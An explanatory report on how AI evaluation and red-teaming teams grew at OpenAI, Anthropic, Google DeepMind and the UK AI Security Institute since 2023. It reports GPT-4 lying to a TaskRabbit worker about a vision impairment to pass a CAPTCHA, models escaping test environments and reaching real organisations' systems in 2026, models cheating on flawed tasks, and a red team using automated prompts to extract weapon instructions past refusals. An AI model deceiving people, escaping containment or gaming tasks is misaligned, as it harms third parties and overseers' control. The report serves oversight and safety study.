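# The growth of hiring for AI evaluation and red-teaming since 2023

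## What do AI evaluators and red-teamers do, and who did the work at the start of 2023?

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to learn what it can do, or tends to do, so that people can judge the risk it poses. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures before anyone else does. Before 2023, both were mostly side duties for researchers or short engagements for outsiders. They have since become a specialty with its own teams, job titles and pay bands, as governments and AI companies have come to worry about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time).

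Three kinds of employer hire for this work. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft test their own models and products. Governments run testing institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The best-known third-party evaluators are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Apollo Research.

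### Measuring an ability and attacking a safeguard

Two pieces of work at UK AISI show how evaluation and red-teaming differ. For the first, staff built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model must complete 32 steps to attack it, from initial exploration to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic had held back from the public because of its hacking ability, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

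A New York Times reporter watched the second kind of work for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Four of the institute's experts were trying to get weapon-making instructions from a chatbot that refuses such requests. When asking in various ways failed, they ran their own algorithm, which sent the chatbot thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced the instructions.

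In the network exercise, the testers tell the model to attack, give it access to the network and measure how far it gets, because they want to know the limit of its ability. The result is a score that people can compare across models. The red team tries to get past the developer's safeguards and needs only one success. It then gives the working attack to the developer, which can then fix the weakness.

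The network exercise is also a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could materially help to cause severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in this category knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. This is hard to measure if the model can tell that it is being tested, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this has become more common.

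Practitioners do not keep to these definitions. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found uncertainty about what "red-teaming" covers and how it relates to the older cybersecurity practice it is named after. They warned that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft's own team, separate red-teaming from benchmarking in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* because a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already thought of. OpenAI called almost all outside testing of GPT-4 red-teaming, including work that most people would now call evaluation. A team's name is therefore a poor guide to what its members do, which matters when counting staff.

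### From a threat to a published result

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, METR founder Beth Barnes explained how evaluators develop their tests. She said they work step by step from a real-world harm to a test they can run on a computer, and that each step can fail.

The chain begins with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen. For the network exercise, the story is roughly that an attacker uses a model to attack a poorly defended company. Evaluators then work out what the model would have to do for the story to come true. Barnes's example was a model that tries to keep itself running outside anyone's control. It would need computers, and might have to find criminal groups willing to rent it servers. This step calls for people who know the field in which the harm would occur, such as security professionals for hacking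 or biologists for pathogens. The New York Times reported that UK AISI has recruited from the intelligence agencies as well as from universities and technology companies.

Next, the team turns each activity into a task that software can run and reset many times. The tasks lose some realism, because evaluators can't let a model commit an actual crime. Barnes thought the most realistic test might be a project lasting several weeks and costing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Evaluators derive shorter, cheaper tasks from such projects and run more of them, which reduces the effect of luck. Software engineers do this work and a domain specialist checks it. Much of it is tedious. For example, a task that runs on a researcher's laptop may be impossible in a data centre, because a website flags the model as a bot and blocks it. UK AISI estimates that thousands of hours of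 work went into its own test suites.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, so that a low score does not simply reflect weak testing. TIME reported in early 2024 that METR's researchers looked for the prompts that gave the best performance, supplied tools that would help with the task, and trained the model further on the skills it would need. Machine-learning engineers do this work, and it can change the result considerably. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for an attempt on its simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

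A failed attempt is therefore hard to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a measured rate of harm never depends on the model alone, because changing the elicitation, scoring rule, threat model or sampling also changes the rate. On this view, a null result is evidence of safety only if evaluators know how often the same procedure succeeds on a reference model that has the ability in question. Very few evaluators report that success rate.

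A human baseline is how well a skilled person would do on the same task. The 20 hours for "The Last Ones" are an estimate. Testing real people is better, partly because it exposes faults in the task. Barnes recalled a research engineer from Anthropic who scored zero on one of METR's tests after spending the whole time on an ambitious method that did not work, so the score was a poor measure of the engineer's ability. Evaluators can hire contractors when the skill is common, but tasks that only a top machine-learning engineer or an experienced hacker could do require people who are in short supply and who also have to help design the tasks.

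Researchers who do the scoring need to be comfortable with statistics. UK AISI counted completed steps as well as full successes and gave the model ten attempts, since a single run could overstate or understate its ability. Barnes compared the difficulty to that of judging a job interview, where a candidate may have seen a very similar question before or misread the instructions for an understandable reason.

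Evaluators then have to explain in the report what conclusions the score supports. UK AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems but did not extend that conclusion to well-defended ones. It was similarly cautious about the model's failure to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of industrial control systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never really reached the industrial part. Such findings also become outdated quickly. When UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model, that version solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Evaluation teams also hire people for policy work, which includes explaining the results to officials and company executives and, at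 METR, recommending which safeguards should follow from which results.

Red-teaming draws on a partly different set of people. Its core workers know how to break things. UK AISI's recruitment notice *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, for example, invites research engineers and scientists. They do not always need advanced mathematics. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as attacks computed from the model's internals, and sometimes better. A red team that probes for weapons knowledge also needs a chemist or biologist who can tell whether the answer it extracted is really dangerous. The job titles and pay bands that employers later advertised follow these divisions fairly closely.

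### Who did the work before and in early 2023

Microsoft had a dedicated team earlier than most. Bullwinkel and colleagues date its official start to 2018, when it grew out of the company's existing red teams. At first it looked for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning systems, and in 2021 it still worked mainly on application security. Its workload changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and of Microsoft's own Bing Chat in February 2023, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The paper, published in January 2025, gives no headcount for the team. It has 26 authors, but authorship is not the same as team membership, and the number doesn't show how large the team was two years earlier.

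At Anthropic, casual workers did the red-teaming. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or at least $15 an hour at the pace the researchers observed, and the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Each worker tried to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and then rated how well the attack had worked.

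The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 of the 324 workers made some 80% of them. Anthropic did not know what expertise the workers had. That was probably good enough for finding offensive language and unethical advice, which is mostly what they found, but it would not have been enough for judging whether a model could help to build a weapon. As for staff, Ganguli and colleagues list 11 of the paper's 36 authors as core contributors, but do not say how much of their time the project took.

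According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and engaged more than 50 before releasing the model in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and education. OpenAI chose them for their earlier research or experience, and acknowledged that this favoured people with more higher education and ties to English-speaking Western countries. The total of more than 50 includes everyone who took part, however briefly, so it does not represent 50 jobs. The report's acknowledgements name 41 outside red-teamers, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

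Weapons experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it shortened research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, although its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Contracted security specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 credits list one lead for the expert red-teaming programme, two co-leads for safety evaluations and about 60 employees as adversarial testers. Many of these testers, including a system administrator and the person who led the infrastructure for running the model, are also credited with quite different work. Much of the company seems to have tried to break GPT-4 at some point, but apparently very few people there did so as their job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not say how many full-time evaluators they had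 in this period, and the government institutes did not yet exist.

One of the outside groups in OpenAI's programme was a new project within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Barnes started the project alone after leaving OpenAI in the summer of 2022, where she had been a researcher for three years. She told TIME that she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and that as one of the company's more outspoken internal critics she expected to be more effective from outside. The project, then called ARC Evals, became METR in December 2023 and had 20 employees in early 2024.

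ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire money and computing power. The testers ran the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They gave it tasks such as installing a language model on a new server or hiring people online for small jobs. In one trial, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

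ARC judged GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. By the standards METR later described, ARC's attempts to draw out the model's abilities were limited, because it could not train GPT-4 further on the tasks and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to repeat the work on the released version, with that further training. OpenAI did not say how many people at ARC had run the test.

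## How did AI developers build their own evaluation and red teams?

Most of the people who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI had other jobs they could return to after its release. Later in 2023, the leading developers started forming teams that stayed together from one model to the next. A major reason was the frontier safety framework, a new kind of published policy in which a developer sets out the safeguards it requires when a model reaches certain levels of ability.

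### Why a safety framework creates permanent jobs

Aleksander Mądry, the head of OpenAI's new Preparedness team, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 how such a policy would work (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023). OpenAI would run evaluations in each category of catastrophic risk and set thresholds that trigger changes to its security, development or release plans. It would also forecast how the risks would grow, so that safeguards would be ready in time. The Preparedness team would do the measuring and report regularly. In a talk the same week, he said that these reports went to the company's leadership and an internal advisory group every month (Madry, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, 2023).

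This work continues after a model is released. The next model may cross a threshold that the last one did not, and tests stop being informative once every new model passes them. A company that promises to act at a threshold therefore has to keep people who can measure whether a model has reached it and write harder tests.

Crossing a threshold also creates work for people who build safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections aimed mainly at weapons risks. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post, cites the triggering of those protections as a reason to hire machine-learning specialists at several levels of seniority, with no safety experience needed. Evaluators' own work continued alongside these jobs. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) many times since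 September 2023, and the version in force from July 2026 also provides for risk reports, which take staff time to prepare, and external reviews of them.

How much work a framework creates depends on its wording. In the 2024 post *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the company's team acknowledged that its Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments, which it attributed to the early stage of the science. One reader objected that the company had promised only to "formulate a response plan" when a model reached a threshold. Even that weak promise requires somebody to run the tests. OpenAI reduced its workload when it revised its framework in April 2025. According to the newsletter Obsolete, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further to do well in risky fields. That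 further training is one of the more laborious parts of elicitation.

Anthropic and OpenAI began building these teams before they had frameworks. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) invited applications to a new team in July 2023, two months before the company had a framework. Five days earlier, developers had promised the White House that they would test their models for risks such as biological and cyber weapons. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 and assigned it to write the framework. Government pressure and early test results seem to have led both companies to start the teams, and the frameworks then gave the teams a recurring task that the companies could not easily drop.

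### OpenAI's Preparedness team

Das (2023), in *AI's DEFCON Team*, reported the launch of OpenAI's Preparedness team on 27 October 2023. Obsolete dates the team to December, when OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI made the team responsible for capability assessment, evaluations and internal red-teaming, and listed four areas of risk: persuasion aimed at individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

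Madry, who was on leave from a professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained in his talk how Preparedness fitted in with OpenAI's other teams. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of OpenAI's current products, and Superalignment dealt with AI systems that would themselves harm people. Preparedness worked between the two, on what he described as bad people doing bad things with AI, and on how that would change as models improved.

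The team seems to have started with very few people. An OpenAI employee posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as leopold named two early members besides Madry. The news site DIGIT found two vacancies at the launch, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. The first would know how the harm happens and the second would turn that knowledge into tests, much like the pairing METR's founder described at her own organisation. OpenAI also used a contest to recruit, offering $25,000 in credits for its models for each of the ten best accounts of an unusual but plausible catastrophic misuse. It said it would look for candidates among the top entrants. Hundreds of people entered, and about 70% wrote about persuasion.

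In September 2023, OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts it could call on for particular projects, replacing the one-off recruitment it had done for GPT-4. Members of the network are not OpenAI staff, so they do not count towards the size of its teams. Madry told his audience that December that OpenAI was trying to build a community of red-teamers and third-party auditors in what he called a nascent field.

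Madry led Preparedness for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning without a public announcement, and a few days later US senators wrote to the chief executive, Sam Altman, about safety at the company. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that safety remained a related part of Madry's new job. A former senior employee was more concerned, telling Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any power.

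Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team, and Tejal Patwardhan, one of its early members, managed the daily work. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, Altman said at the time that Candela would share the responsibility with Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's safety work. Weng left the company in November 2024.

Sources disagree about when Candela stepped down as OpenAI's head of Preparedness. Engadget dates his move to July 2025, when he announced that he would lead recruiting at OpenAI. But Obsolete reported in mid-April that he had stepped down about three weeks earlier to become, in his own words, an intern on a team working on healthcare. His LinkedIn profile already described him as the former head of Preparedness. Late March 2025 is therefore the better date, and the July announcement was probably about a later move inside the company.

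OpenAI did not name a successor that spring. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the company had put all governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair changes every year. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired it at the time. Evaluators at OpenAI have been harder to count since then because they may not belong to the Preparedness team.

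On 27 December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. He wrote that models were "starting to present some real challenges", citing mental health and models' growing skill at finding security flaws. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reported that Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro's appointment on 3 February 2026. Scandinaro came from a safety team at Anthropic, where he had worked since May 2025. Before that, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind and worked on synthetic training data. Preparedness had gone about ten months without a publicly named head.

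OpenAI has not published the size of the Preparedness team at any point in this history.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham has led Anthropic's Frontier Red Team since it began. He was appointed in November 2022, according to a CV he gave to a congressional committee (Graham, 2025). He has a doctorate in machine learning and had spent the two years before that appointment advising the British prime minister on science and technology.

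Anthropic wanted permanent staff because of the team's early method. In the first half of 2023, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to get round the model's refusals and judged whether its answers would help to make a biological weapon. Anthropic then wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could run on every later model. The crowdworkers it had hired in 2022 to provoke bad behaviour could not have done the experts' work or built the tests. The company asked for technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly and left the biology to outside experts.

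Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that the team had grown to 11 people. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, put it at about 15 researchers in September 2025, and Graham said that December that it had 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. The first figure may not be comparable with the other two, because it counts people rather than researchers. If they are comparable, the team added about four members in nine months and then stayed the same size through the autumn. Anthropic as a whole was growing much faster, and in the week of Goldman's article it announced that it had raised $13 billion.

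*Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described the Anthropic team's work on four model releases in a single year. Goldman reported that the team ran thousands of tests in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, and that its results led to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Its members included a bioengineer, three physicists and a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Graham said the quality he most wanted was "craftiness".

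Anthropic's Frontier Red Team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to the technical leadership. The team had an explicit duty to publicise its findings. Goldman wrote that the comparable teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to research and technical security.

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the new Anthropic Institute, together with its researchers on the social and economic effects of AI. Clark leads the institute and has given up his policy post. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the institute started with about 30 people and that Clark expected the number to double every year. The 30 include economists and social scientists, so the red team was smaller. Anthropic has not published a separate figure for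 the red team since the move.

### Google DeepMind's safety teams

Google DeepMind divides the work among more teams. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* describes an AI Safety and Alignment organisation led by Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo. Its responsibilities ranged from preventing bad medical advice to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. By 2024 the AGI side had two teams. AGI Alignment studies how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and Frontier Safety writes the Frontier Safety Framework and runs the dangerous-capability evaluations.

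A reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* asked how large the two groups were and was told that any number between 30 and 50 was "defensible", depending on where one drew the boundary. Membership had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by that point in 2024, so the groups had nearly doubled in less than two years.

That figure is the only one Google DeepMind has given for the size of this work, and it is not a count of evaluators. It includes alignment researchers who do not run capability tests. It leaves out the people who work on present-day harms and resistance to attacks, including a separate team, Gemini Safety, that does a great deal of automated red-teaming. The team told another reader that Google DeepMind seldom publishes that kind of work because most of it applies known techniques. Google DeepMind has not published the number of people in Frontier Safety alone.

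Google DeepMind has since divided this work among more specialized teams. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of safety research, lists a Frontier Safety Risk Assessment team that handles evaluations, threat models and the framework. A Mitigations team works on refusals and on blocking abusive accounts, and a Loss of Control team tests whether a model would act against its operators. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it regularly evaluated its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the team promoted the framework to applicants, saying that it let a group that was small by Google's standards set the approach for the whole company.

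### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's AI red team is older than any of these and has based its work more on the company's products than on a set of capability thresholds. Microsoft has not published the team's size.

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both published frontier frameworks in 2025, so they too need people to test whether their models reach the thresholds. Neither has published the size of its evaluation or red team. Goldman reported that Yann LeCun, then chief scientist of Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, thought catastrophic risks overblown and considered current models "dumber than a cat". His opinion doesn't show how many testers Meta employed, and it would be hard for a company to find out whether the risks are overblown without testing its models.

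### Staffing after the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its own models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team carried out the review by going back through transcripts of past evaluations, which few people had expected evaluators to need to do.

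Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it wrote that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company-wide effort began in early April, before the incidents, because Anthropic had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Researchers also rotated out of model training to help. The reassignment was temporary, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. None of the 150 became evaluators as part of this move, and Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

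After July, Anthropic mostly changed its procedures. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It then asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. Before a test, they should have the model try to escape under close human supervision and check that the task is solvable, since models look for ways around impossible tasks. Each of these steps adds hours of skilled labour to an evaluation. Anthropic did not say whether it had hired anyone to do this work.

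Human review was already a bottleneck by spring 2026, when Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. Its software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as tasks that a model could cheat on. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

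OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded 32 openings at Anthropic for safety and security specialists in mid-July, two weeks before the company disclosed its own incidents. The openings covered fraud, explosives, cybercrime and nuclear weapons. The number of vacancies doesn't show how large any team was or how many people Anthropic went on to hire.

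The visible changes at OpenAI were in management, and they also began before the disclosure. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) added that a single executive would take charge of both research and safety. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of the same sort of restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts could be partly right if the team kept its name while its members moved to other managers, as some of its work had in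 2025, but published sources don't settle the question.

In October 2026 OpenAI brought back Madry, who had left in May. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that he would work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the safety of increasingly capable models. Pachocki described the subject as the pace of progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy, which sounds broader than Madry's old job. Madry wrote that safety now had to become a central priority.

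OpenAI also gave some of the new testing to its models. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that teams of its strongest models continuously attack its containment system, trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This kind of red-teaming can expand greatly without a matching increase in staff. OpenAI did not publish the number of people who supervise it.

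### Can an internal team hold up a release?

When OpenAI announced Preparedness, a reader of leopold's recruitment post asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its AGI research. If not, the reader wrote, the team might be "safety-washing". Another reader replied that it was good in itself for a company to pay people to study the dangers of its technology, and that one company's decision to stop would not stop the others. At Madry's talk, an audience member pointed out that the advisory group consisted entirely of OpenAI employees, who were unlikely to be a neutral sample. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger, but said that the group existed to guide internal decisions and also took outside input.

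Anthropic's critics focused on the red team's place in the policy division. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red-teaming, told Goldman that a team's position in the organisation shapes its incentives, and that the arrangement probably helped the company in Washington. Clark called the placement "very intentional", because the team's evidence was meant to inform public debate as well as company decisions. He later told Field that Anthropic saw its safety research as a profit centre, since customers buy from companies they trust. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep paying for the team, but it does much less to reassure anyone who wonders how the company would handle a finding that would lose it customers. Clark said that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed that openness would be important in such a case, but also that Anthropic divides most of its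 computing power week by week and has reserved no fixed share for the institute.

In February 2025 five members of Anthropic's red team were at a conference in California when they received results suggesting that an unreleased model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which relays an investigation by TIME, says that they studied the data for hours but could not decide whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days. The delay is better evidence than a statement of intent that a small internal team can hold up a product. But 10 days is short, and Herb Lin of Stanford told Goldman that the real test would come when security concerns conflicted with the company's business interests.

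OpenAI's record is more mixed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was not very fair and that OpenAI's practices remained rigorous. By November 2026 the company had a much stronger answer, because it had paused some internal training, held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. These were substantial sacrifices, but OpenAI made them after its models had attacked another company, so they are weak evidence of what an evaluation team could have achieved on its own beforehand.

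The complaint about instability applies mainly to OpenAI. Graham has run Anthropic's team since 2022, and there is no published record of comparable turnover at Google DeepMind. OpenAI also lost staff outside Preparedness. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for its major releases, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic about what he saw as the company's broken culture. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported Robinson's view that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants.

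OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. In *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, the three disputed this and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, the case shows a limit of working internally, since the employer decides which facts an employee may share with outsiders.

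A team of 15 can run thousands of automated tests and hire contractors for the rest, so its size matters less than it first appears. A more basic objection, from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that nobody yet has a method for testing such systems safely and effectively. If he is right, a larger team would produce more results without making them more trustworthy. Clark told Goldman that he trusted the red team's scores because the tests had never been published, so models could not have learned the answers in advance. That secrecy also prevents anyone outside Anthropic from checking whether the tests measure what the company thinks they measure.

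A team's size does not show how much authority it has. In 2023, Madry said that OpenAI's advisory group made recommendations. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its staff advisory group "may" review safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company did not say that the people who run the tests can block a release themselves.

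## How did the UK AI Security Institute hire its technical staff?

In 2023 the British government decided to employ its own testers, arguing that AI companies would otherwise be assessing their own models. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the effort in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join the department that April. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) described his work and advertised for more researchers.

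### From a taskforce to an institute

The UK AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, led by the tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it had an initial £100 million and was modelled on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By September 2023, when the government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, he had recruited a small group of researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations.

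The institute's first senior researchers were academics who could keep their university posts. Yarin Gal became research director and remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became director and led the civil servants.

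The taskforce also brought in outside experts. ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, and the security company Trail of Bits worked with it in the weeks before the summit. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment to develop tests of social harm. With its partners' help, the taskforce was able to demonstrate AI risks to world leaders less than five months after Hogarth arrived, despite having few staff of its own. It had 11 partner organisations by the end of October and more than 20 by February 2024.

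In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced two recruits from outside academia. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence. Rumman Chowdhury ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and had led a very large public red-teaming event that summer. She joined to help develop the taskforce's evaluations of AI's effects on society.

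On 2 November 2023, at the end of the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said this put the taskforce on a permanent footing, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised investment for the rest of the decade. Recruits could therefore expect their jobs to outlast the summit. Nine leading AI companies had also agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Under this agreement, each new model brought the institute more work, much as the frontier safety frameworks did for the companies' own teams.

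### Counting the technical staff

At first Hogarth published his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI instead of a headcount. The total was 3 in June 2023, 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. One senior hire could raise it a great deal, so it is a poor guide to how many people could run tests. In October the taskforce claimed to have tripled the capacity of its research team. This matches the rise from 50 to 150 years, so it probably does not mean that the number of researchers had tripled.

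The first headcount after Rajkumar comes from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. The answer uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government dropped in November 2023, so it probably dates from September or October of that year. The next two headcounts come from Hogarth (2024), *AI Safety Institute*, and UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The 2026 figures come from the institute's website, The New York Times and an interview with the institute's chief scientist, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. Del Mar (2026), *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model*, an automated summary of that interview, also gives a total for all staff.

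| Date | Number | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in the department | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Probably September or October 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the taskforce | Parallel Parliament |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | AISI |
| March 2026 | Roughly 100 | Technical experts | The Cognitive Revolution |
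| March 2026 | About 200 | All staff | Del Mar |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | Employees | The New York Times |
| July 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AISI |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AISI |

UK AISI's 23 researchers in February 2024 were probably its whole technical team. Its list of past blog posts describes them as new since October, but the team's combined experience grew by only 18 years over roughly the same period, which would be very little for 23 additional people.

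Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. It is unclear whether he met that target, or when the number passed 100. Neither *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) nor *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) gives a headcount.

The introduction to UK AISI's blog page also still included the old figure of "over 30" in March 2026, when the institute had about 100 technical staff. By late October the introduction gave over 100, but the summary of the May 2024 report further down the page still mentions more than 30 researchers. Citing that number without its date would understate the team's current size by a factor of about three.

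The New York Times figure may be a count of technical staff applied to the whole institute. If the institute had more than 100 technical staff, it must have had well over 100 employees, because it also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Del Mar's total of about 200 would make the technical staff roughly half of the institute, which is plausible, but that total comes from an automated summary, which is weak evidence. UK AISI's own description of its staff gives no total.

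### What a ministry could offer

The taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and acknowledged that it could not compete on pay. According to The New York Times, staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is far more than civil servants at that level usually earn, but many recruits gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars.

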